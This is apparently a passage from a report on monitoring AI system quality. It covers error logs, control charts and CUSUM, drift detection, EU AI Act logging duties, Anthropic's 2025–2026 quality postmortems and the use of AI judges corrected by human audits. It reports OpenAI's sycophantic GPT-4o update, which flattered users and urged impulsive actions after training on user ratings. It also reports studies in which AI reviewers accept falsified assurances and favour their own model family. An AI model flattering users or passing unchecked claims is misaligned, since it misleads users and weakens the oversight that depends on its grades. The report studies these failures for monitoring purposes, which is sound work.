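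None of these figures is an error rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits* gives a partial answer. It reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases. If such use is growing quickly, the number of error cases can rise while the error rate per filing falls.

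The missing denominator also prevents comparisons between groups. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of his entries as involving people who represent themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, but he warns that these shares do not show how the groups' error rates compare. His 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases, whereas the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). The two totals cover different places and periods and use different criteria, so one cannot be used to correct the other.

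Even the mix of errors partly reflects how easy each type is to find. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented cases and 26% were misrepresentations of real ones. A quick search exposes an invented case, but somebody has to read a real decision to discover that a lawyer has misrepresented it. Misrepresentations could therefore be more common than inventions and still appear less often in the database.

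### What users' ratings missed at OpenAI

User ratings provide far more data than complaints, but people can rate an answer highly because they like it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some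 were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests before release tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Within days something was clearly wrong, and the company began a full withdrawal on 28 April.

The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as a reward, so the model learned to produce answers that people rated highly. OpenAI believes that this reward can favour agreeable answers and that, together with other changes, it weakened the main reward that had held sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured success partly by the same kind of rating. Because the test shared this weakness with the training, its good result was poor evidence that the training had worked.

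OpenAI concluded that it should give hands-on testing more weight, and promised to block releases based on such evidence even when A/B tests look good. The episode supports that conclusion, but it is a single case that became known because it went wrong. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of harmless updates that testers had also found slightly off, so it's unclear how often such unease is a false alarm. A team could ask uneasy testers for examples and then design a test that counts them.

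The summary team would have a similar problem if it asked officials to rate each summary. An official who hasn't read the transcript can judge whether the summary is clear and short, but not whether it omits the applicant's injuries. Complaints are still useful as an early warning, and they feature in Anthropic's two accounts of degraded quality, described in the next section.

### When people are judged by error counts

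Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge for monitoring. Rao and colleagues quote a version in which a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Error logs are especially vulnerable to this because the people whose work they measure often write the entries.

Suppose a manager tells reviewers to halve the number of errors that colleagues later report. Reviewers caught 80% of wrong drafts at launch, so they would have to catch 90%. They could much more easily ask colleagues to mention mistakes in person instead of logging them. They could also record a wrong date as a change of wording, or choose a lower severity. The monthly total would fall, but the team would lose information it needs to prevent further errors.

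Rewarding reviewers for finding errors causes a different problem, because they may start to edit drafts that were already correct. In the first section's example, reviewers changed 18 of 900 correct drafts and introduced errors into 6. If they changed 90 and introduced errors at the same rate, they would add 30 errors, more than the 20 AI errors that got past review at launch.

Legal Reader puts recorded fines for AI errors in court at more than $1.15 million. Such penalties give lawyers a strong reason to check citations before filing, but also a reason to say nothing if they discover a false one in an old filing. Either response would reduce the number of known cases, but only checking would reduce the number of errors.

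It helps if the people who count errors are not the ones held responsible for them. Auditors from outside the team can estimate the error rate from random samples, and the log can be used to identify the kinds of mistakes that occur. If reports fall over many months but the audited error rate doesn't, people have probably become less willing to report errors.

### Logging and monitoring duties in the EU

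The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires some record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include those that help authorities examine asylum applications. It would cover a tool like the Home Office's in an EU country unless an exemption applied, but it doesn't govern how the Home Office handles asylum claims in the UK. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

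Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them.

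Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as asylum and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

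A team could meet these duties and still know little about its reliability. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or require deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Article 12 requires logs to record who verified a result, but only for certain remote biometric identification systems. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. In the earlier example, appeals exposed errors over ten months, and a team that kept logs for only six months would have deleted those of the oldest cases by then.

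### What one complete record can prove

*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes a test of record-keeping. Staff pick one recent case that an AI system influenced and try to reconstruct it from the records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The resulting file must show the input, the output, any human edits and the final action, with times. It must also identify the model, instructions and settings in force that day, the sources of the main inputs, and the person responsible for the review. Bouzoukas treats a failure to produce the file as a sign of weak controls rather than proof of wrongdoing.

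A saved record of prompts and drafts can establish what happened. Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which a police officer gave interview transcripts to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim's statement "to achieve the highest sentence". Someone reading the finished statement might never suspect that instruction, but a stored prompt proves that somebody gave it. The draft needs storing too, because running the prompt again may not reproduce it.

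A perfect record can document a wrong summary, so an auditor still has to compare the summary with the transcript. One case also provides almost no information about the error rate, particularly if staff chose it because its records were tidy.

The log is weakest as a record of the reviewer's judgement. It may show that reviewer R7 had a draft open for 40 minutes and accepted it without changes. The entry would be the same whether she compared every paragraph with the transcript and found nothing wrong or spent 35 of those minutes answering emails.

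## Telling a real change from chance

Error counts vary even when the work has not changed. If 5% of drafts are wrong and an auditor grades 100 random drafts a week, she will find between 3 and 7 errors in about three weeks out of four, and 9 or more about once every 16 weeks. A manager who investigated every count of 9 or more would do so about three times a year when nothing had changed. To avoid this, the team needs a series of comparable figures and a rule for how large a change must be before anyone acts on it.

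### Old cases and new ones

A team can measure a weekly error rate on a fixed test set or on fresh samples. A fixed test set is a collection of old cases with settled reference labels, which the team runs through the AI system each week. A fresh sample is a random selection of that week's live work.

The fixed test set keeps the cases and the standard of correctness constant, and doesn't involve the reviewers. Suppose the team keeps 100 old transcripts, each with an agreed list of important facts, and the number of wrong summaries rises from 5 to 13. The cause must be a change in the AI system, random variation in its output, or a difference in how the summaries were marked. The team can also compare the results case by case. Suppose 10 summaries have gone from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur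 only about 4% of the time.

A fixed test set represents the work as it was when the team chose the cases. Its score won't change if interviews have since become longer or reviewers have started to skim. Fresh samples cover the current work, but only the sampling method and the marking form stay the same, so any of the four changes in the first section can affect the error rate. It therefore helps to use both. If the error rate on fresh samples rises while the fixed-set score stays level, the team should first check the mix of cases and the auditors.

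### Fixed questions for ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this kind, compared answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

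*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay, argued that many readers had mistaken the first version of the study for proof that GPT-4 had become less able, when it showed only that the model responded differently. The essay also criticised the coding test, because by June GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail even when the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these 50 problems, though a workflow that ran its output directly would still have broken.

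The dispute about prime numbers is harder to settle. The study first tested only primes. Critics found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers and found that accuracy still fell to 51%. The results probably differ because the critics left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised study included many even numbers, which are easy to recognise. These models are long obsolete, but any fixed test set can mislead in the same way if its cases or marking rules favour one version's usual way of answering.

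An average can also hide many individual changes. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8% of the answers may have gone from right to wrong while 4% went the other way. Some changes are random variation. In an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, but when the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's also differed between runs. A team can estimate how much of a change is noise by running its own test set twice on the same version.

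Later researchers tested more often. *ChatLog* (2023) records ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every day and every month. Running whole benchmarks this often is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper method. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability, and some providers return the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the start of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked four providers about earlier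 suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details.

Most services don't return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the first word of the reply varies between two or more options, because even a tiny change to the model tends to make the reply start with the same word every time. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, and 8 appeared to change. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

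Neither method measures whether the answers have become better or worse. A detected change is a reason to rerun the team's own test set.

### Building a control chart

For fresh samples, the usual tool is a control chart, which plots a figure over time with limits marking its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends these charts for AI systems in hospitals. It distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which has a specific source such as a software update. An alarm means a special cause is likely, and people then have to find it.

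The team first chooses a baseline from a period in which the work seemed stable. Suppose the AI error rate was 5%, and the auditor now grades 100 drafts a week, about twice the pace in the earlier sections. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly rate varies by chance, is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or 2.2 percentage points. The customary limits are three standard deviations from the baseline, as in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*:

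upper limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n) = 5% + 6.5% = 11.5%

The auditor therefore raises an alarm at 12 errors or more. The lower limit would be below zero, so this chart can never signal an improvement.

If the error rate stays at 5%, a false alarm occurs about once every 234 weeks, or four and a half years. But if the rate rises to 8%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is only about 10%, so detecting the change takes nearly ten weeks on average. At about 460 drafts a week, the AI system would produce about 135 extra errors in that time.

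Lowering the limit to two standard deviations, or 9.4%, cuts the average delay to less than four weeks, but false alarms come about every 35 weeks. A team can get the same result by accident if it estimates the baseline as 4% when the true rate is 5%. The three-sigma limit is then 9.9%, which, like 9.4%, triggers an alarm at 10 errors.

False alarms also increase with the number of charts. A team with 20 charts, one for each kind of interview and each based on 100 checks a week, would have a false alarm about every 12 weeks. Clustered errors cause more false alarms because they make the weekly count vary more than the formula assumes.

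### CUSUM: adding up small excesses

A control chart treats each week separately, so five slightly bad weeks in a row raise no alarm. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the small excesses. Each week the auditor adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero.

Suppose the allowance is 7, between the 5 errors she normally expects and the 8 that the team wants to notice, and she raises an alarm when the total reaches 6. If she finds 8, 6, 10, 9 and 8 errors in five successive weeks, the weekly totals are 1, 0, 3, 5 and 6, so she raises an alarm in the fifth week. None of these counts reaches the control chart's limit of 12.

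With a threshold of 6, the CUSUM has almost the same false-alarm rate as the control chart, so their delays can be compared. The table gives the average number of weeks until an alarm.

| True error rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 234 | 229 |
| 8% | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| 12% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The CUSUM detects the rise to 8% about four weeks sooner but has no advantage when the rate jumps to 12%. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, CUSUM is more efficient for shifts between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. The manual cites a 1976 result that a CUSUM chart designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation (here, a rise to about 7.2%) does so about four times as fast as an ordinary control chart.

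*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compared several charts in a simulation of doctors ordering unnecessary bone scans. An ordinary control chart took 23.0 quarters on average to detect a change, and two versions of CUSUM took 7.2 and 6.7. An exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent results more weight than old ones, was the fastest at 5.5 quarters. The ranking may differ elsewhere because it depends on the size of the change and on how often each chart raises false alarms.

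The team can also update a CUSUM after every check instead of once a week. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the scores in terms of the normal rate, θ₀, and the worse rate to be detected, θ₁:

score for an error = log(θ₁/θ₀)

score for a correct result = log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀))

For rates of 5% and 8%, each error adds 0.47 to the total and each correct draft subtracts 0.032, so the total tends to rise once more than about 6.4% of drafts are wrong. The weekly allowance of 7 errors in 100 is this figure, rounded.

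### A baseline that moves with the errors

Many monitoring systems compare each week with the recent past, so that nobody has to choose a baseline by hand. This can hide a slow change. Suppose the AI error rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the baseline is the average of the previous 12 weeks. Those weeks are on average 6.5 weeks old, so the current rate stays only about 0.65 percentage points above the baseline. After 50 weeks, the error rate has doubled to 10%, but the baseline has also risen, to 9.35%.

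The control chart's limits rise with its baseline. In week 50, the chart with the moving baseline would need 19 errors to raise an alarm, and the chance of that is less than 1%. A chart that kept the original limit of 11.5% would have a 30% chance of raising an alarm that week, and would more likely than not have raised one by about week 25, when the error rate was 7.5%. A CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline is also suitable. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, names gradual shifts as the method's primary use.

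Hospital researchers have used a fixed baseline. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tracked how often newborns scored low on an assessment of their condition five minutes after birth. They calculated normal rates from births in 2001 to 2004 and compared the 2005 rates against them, with separate charts for first-time mothers and women who had given birth before.

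A moving baseline is useful for detecting sudden changes. The study that tracked 189 model services hourly compared each set of 24 measurements with the previous 24 and judged the difference against the service's recent variation. This method works well when a provider swaps one model for another overnight, but it could miss a change spread over several months.

A fixed baseline will eventually become outdated too, for instance when the team adopts a better model and 5% is no longer normal. The team should then set a new baseline, state the date and reason for the change, and keep the old line on the chart. If it resets the baseline after every unexplained alarm, it has a moving baseline again.

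### Watching inputs without reference labels

Grading is slow, but the software can record features of each case as it arrives, such as its length, its language or whether an interpreter was present. Input-drift detection compares these features with those of cases from an earlier period, and it needs no reference labels.

In the earlier spot-check example, a tenth of the interviews were long ones with an interpreter. With 460 interviews a week, the three-sigma limit for that share is about 14.2%. If the share doubles to 20%, the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm in the first week. The team can also predict the effect on final results from the error rates it has already measured, 1% for ordinary interviews and 12% for long ones:

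0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.2%

The rate was 2.1% before. The prediction holds only if the error rates within the two groups have stayed the same, so auditors still have to check some of the new cases.

Some changes in the inputs are harmless. For example, a new template for transcripts may alter their average length without making them harder to summarise. A team that tracks dozens of features will also often see one of them change.

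Input monitoring misses what specialists call concept drift, where the right answer changes but the inputs don't. Suppose a court rules that journalists from a certain country are at risk. Applicants' interviews stay the same, and the AI system still leaves brief mentions of newspaper work out of its summaries, but that omission now matters. The input charts stay flat, and the fixed test set also misses the problem because experts wrote its reference labels before the ruling. The team will find it only by grading recent summaries by the new standard.

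Unlabeled outputs can also provide a warning. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones, since a vendor's unannounced update may not trigger ordinary error alarms. Tracking length would have caught the change in GPT-4's answers about prime numbers, whose average length fell from 638 characters to 4. But GPT-4's programming answers became 20% longer as the code inside them improved, so a change in length is only a reason to check the outputs.

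### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two unusually detailed accounts of quality problems that its own tests missed. One of them, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), covers August and early September of that year.

The first bug began on 5 August. At first it sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that engineers had set up for a forthcoming version able to handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

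The errors were also concentrated on certain users, because once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The second bug came from a faulty server setting on 25 August. It occasionally caused Claude to produce words or symbols that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious mistakes in code. The bug affected three models for three days to about a week.

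The third bug also dates from late August. When Claude writes, the software ranks the possible next words by probability. A fault in this step sometimes removed the most probable word. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this deeper fault. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and believes it may have affected two others.

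Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It fixed the second bug on 2 September and began deploying fixes for the others on 4 September, though some rollouts lasted until mid-September.

### Three product changes in 2026

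The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026. This time, the faults were in the software around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude Code reasons before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that quality would drop only slightly. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

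A change released on 26 March was meant to delete old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

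On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test then showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

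Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many users suspected the company was saving computing power, though Anthropic says it never degrades its models on purpose.

### What hid the faults and what revealed them

| Fault | What hid it | What revealed it |
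|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Small share of requests at first; Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes | Complaints that grew and persisted |
| Nonsensical words | Occasional errors that overlapped with the other bugs | The investigation that followed the complaints |
| Most probable word removed | An old workaround; later, failures that came and went with unrelated conditions | Signs of it in Haiku 3.5, then complaints about another model |
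| Less reasoning by default | A deliberate change with only a slight loss in tests | Complaints |
| Deleted reasoning | Only resumed sessions affected; two unrelated experiments hid it from staff | Complaints with specific examples |
| Limits on length | Too narrow a set of tests | Broader tests with instructions removed |

The wrong-server bug would have been almost invisible in an overall average. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, an error rate of 5% would have risen only to about 5.8%. The control chart above, with 100 checks a week, would take about 80 weeks on average to detect that increase. The problem was much larger, though, for a user whose whole conversation went to the wrong server. Separate figures for each server type would have helped reveal the bug. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

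The 3% drop, by contrast, was difficult to see because it was small. Under the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% in a model's score on a coding test takes about 2,900 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a small test could still easily show no change.

In both episodes, overlapping faults made the complaints hard to interpret. In 2026, each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. A chart of total complaints could show that something was wrong but not that it had several causes. Specific examples were more useful because engineers could try to reproduce them.

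Complaints came first in both years. Anthropic doesn't say how often such warnings are false alarms, and neither does OpenAI in its account of sycophancy. Anthropic is also describing its own mistakes, and outside measurements don't establish how bad the decline was. Nolan reports that the head of TrustedSec, a security firm, put the fall in code quality at 47%. That figure isn't comparable with the 3% drop, because his team counted defects, security problems and completed tasks, while the 3% came from a single test of one change.

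The faults of 2026 did not affect the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the models. A customer who ran a fixed test set through the API every day would have seen no drop in its scores while its programmers struggled with Claude Code. Many Anthropic staff were also less likely to notice the faults, because they used a different build from the public one. A team should therefore run its tests through the same product and settings that its staff use, and include long sessions resumed after a break.

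## Using AI judges to extend human checks

The control charts in the previous section used 100 human checks a week, because an auditor may need more than an hour to compare a summary with its transcript. An AI judge, a model that grades an AI system's outputs, can grade all 460 of the week's drafts. This helps most with small groups of cases, such as interviews that went through one interpreting service, because a random audit includes only a few of them. But the judge makes mistakes too, so its flag rate (the share of outputs it marks as wrong) is not the error rate.

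### Setting up a judge

The team writes a rubric of criteria the draft must meet and puts it in a prompt with the transcript and the draft. For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict and quotes the transcript lines that support it, so an auditor can check a flag quickly. The draft counts as wrong if it fails any criterion. The team should record the judge's model version, prompt and rubric, because a change to any of them can change the grades.

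Separate yes-or-no criteria are safer than one overall score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two AI models rate 165 papers from a machine-learning conference from 1 to 10. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

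Asking a judge which of two drafts is better has a different weakness, because its choice can change when the drafts are shown in the opposite order. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) presented pairs of answers in both orders to judges from four model families in *Who Judges Matters*. The two orders gave different results in 55.4% of cases.

To compare the judge with people, auditors grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The overall agreement rate is a poor summary because, when errors are rare, the judge can agree with the auditors on most items even if it misses most of the errors. The team therefore needs the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate separately.

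### How many errors AI reviewers miss

Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers. For example, an abstract might describe a method as 2.5 times as fast when the results still showed 2.25. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, claims and figures. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not received.

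The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are far behind today's best, so these detection rates are weak evidence of how well a current judge would do. Alharbi also didn't test people on the same errors. The effect of the instruction still matters to anyone who tracks a flag rate, because a better prompt can produce more flags when the drafts have not changed.

Judges may also accept reassuring statements without checking them. *Trusting the Tool* tested 11 model configurations from four vendors on security reviews of program code. The models received notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of the real flaws. When the notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, it found 64%. The same kind of false assurance significantly reduced detection in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 percentage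 points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, since the models tended to look for the check and find it.

The models failed mainly because they didn't check the assurances. In its reviews, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. A prompt that presented assurances as claims to verify seemed to work at first, but on new code the gain was much smaller and could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate step and showing the model which ones had failed raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

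The team should not tell the judge that a reviewer has already verified the draft. Summaries differ from program code, but this precaution takes little effort.

### Correcting the judge with human audits

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines the judge's grades for all outputs with human grades for a random sample:

corrected error rate = judge's flag rate on all outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the audited outputs

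A grade is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. The auditor's grade minus the judge's is +1 when the auditor finds an error that the judge missed, −1 when the judge flags an output that the auditor considers correct, and 0 when they agree.

Suppose the judge flags 6% of 10,000 drafts. Auditors grade a random 400 of them and find 36 wrong (9%), while the judge flags 20 of the same 400 (5%). The corrected error rate is:

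6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%

This figure is higher than the auditors' 9% because the sample happened to contain fewer flagged drafts than the full set. If the judge's flags tend to coincide with errors, the sample probably also contained slightly too few errors.

The precision depends on how often the judge and the auditors disagree. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance, which we can write as:

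variance = j(1 − j)/N + (D − b²)/n

Here j is the judge's flag rate on N outputs, D is the share of the n audited outputs on which judge and auditor disagree, and b is their average difference. Suppose 16 of the judge's 20 flags were right. The judge then missed 20 errors and flagged 4 correct drafts, so D is 24 out of 400, or 6%, and b is 4%. The 95% margin is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the 400 human checks alone. Without the judge, the team would need about 540 human checks for the same precision.

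The Rogan–Gladen correction, which this report applied earlier to an auditor's mistakes, gives an error rate of 11.3% from the same data, with a margin of about 5 points. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always the more precise of the two in large samples.

### What a poor judge costs

Now suppose the judge flags drafts at random. It still flags 6% of all drafts and 20 of the audited 400, but only about 2 of those 20 are among the 36 errors. The corrected estimate is still 10%, but the judge's flags now differ from the audit results on 52 drafts instead of 24, so the margin of error grows to about 3.5 points, which is wider than it would be with no judge.

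A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The random audit measures the average gap between the judge and the auditors, whatever the cause, and the formula adds that gap back.

A later version of the method protects against a useless judge by giving it a weight, w:

corrected error rate = human rate + w × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on audited outputs)

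In the example, this is 9% + w × (6% − 5%). A weight of 1 gives 10% and a weight of 0.5 gives 9.5%. As *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) points out, a weight of zero gives the ordinary human estimate. The team can calculate the best weight from the audited outputs, and it will be close to zero for a judge that flags at random. But estimating the weight from few audits can add a lot of uncertainty, according to research that Choi and colleagues cite.

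### When audits stop and the judge changes

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, and the AI judge flags half of those and 1% of the correct ones. Its flag rate is 5.9%, and the correction from human audits adds the other 4.1 points. The vendor then updates the judge, which now catches 70% of wrong drafts. Its flag rate rises to 7.9%, the correction falls to 2.1 points, and the corrected error rate stays at 10%.

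If the team has stopped its human audits, the manager sees only the jump in the flag rate. Adding the old correction would give an error rate of 12%, although the drafts are as good as before. The change of judge could also hide a real improvement. If the AI error rate fell to 7% when the team switched judges, the flag rate would be 5.8%, almost the same as before. Without human grades for the new period, nobody can tell how much of a change in the flag rate comes from the drafts and how much from the judge.

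Keeping the same judge helps but isn't always possible, since vendors can change a model without changing how customers connect to it. Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate on new work. For example, a different drafting model might make fewer wrong statements but more omissions, and if the judge is worse at spotting omissions, the old correction would be too small.

The human grades from earlier audits remain useful when the judge changes. The team can run the new judge on all the old drafts, including those that auditors graded, and recalculate the old period's error rate. The flag rate and the correction must come from the same version of the judge, because a correction based on the old judge would bias an estimate that used the new judge's flag rate.

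### Judges that favour their own model family

A judge may be more lenient towards drafts from a related model. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgements from four older families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No model judged its own answers. On average, judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer scored it 6.7 percentage points higher than the other judges did. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

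Differences in answer quality can distort measurements of a judge's bias toward its own model family. Comparing how Qwen's judge treated Qwen's answers and other answers suggested a bias of 16 points, while the same comparison suggested none for Yi's judge. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, which statistically accounted for much of the bias, although the study doesn't show that predictability caused it.

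Evidence from other models is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own answers fairly strongly and GPT-4o did so relatively little. *CAREBench* (2026) used three leading models to judge answers for child safety and found no strong tendency for them to pass answers from their own model families. The results may differ because *CAREBench* measured how often answers failed a safety standard, whereas Awuni and colleagues made judges choose between two answers.

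If the summary team's vendor switched to a drafting model in the same family as the judge, the flag rate could fall without any improvement in the drafts. Human audits would correct for this if the team calculated the correction separately before and after the switch. Choosing a judge from another family may reduce favouritism, but it doesn't remove the mistakes that models from different companies share.

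### When a judge saves human work

A judge reduces the auditors' workload only if it separates right from wrong outputs well. Choi and colleagues tested this with eight models, each judging the other seven models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They calculated how many human labels it would take to measure each judge's error rates and compared that with the number needed to check the answers directly at the same precision.

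With up to 8,000 text questions, using an AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings. With 1,000 questions that included images, it saved no labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The largest saving, about 31% of the labels, would have come from using GPT-5.5 to judge Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones.

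The cost of running the judge also matters. In the six successful pairings, using a judge became cheaper than direct checking once the cost of a human label passed a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. An hour of an auditor's time probably costs more than any of these thresholds, so the judge's accuracy should concern the summary team more than its price.

The count of 6 in 56 depends partly on the method. Choi and colleagues used a Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI with a well-chosen weight might reduce the human labels needed in other pairings. But their calculation favours the judge in some ways, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge on, and assume that the judge's behaviour is stable and the human labels are correct.

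### Letting the judge guide the audit

Judges can also help decide which outputs people check. Gao and colleagues propose a method in which several judges grade each output as it arrives. The software uses past audits to predict how uncertain the human grade is, and gives uncertain outputs a higher chance of an audit. Every output has at least a small chance of being audited, and the software weights the results to account for these different chances when it produces a confidence sequence.

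The researchers tried average audit rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The summary team's 200 checks on 2,000 summaries would be an audit rate of 10%. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, three judges and a 20% audit rate, the method needed 620 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, while PPI with uniform random audits needed 880.

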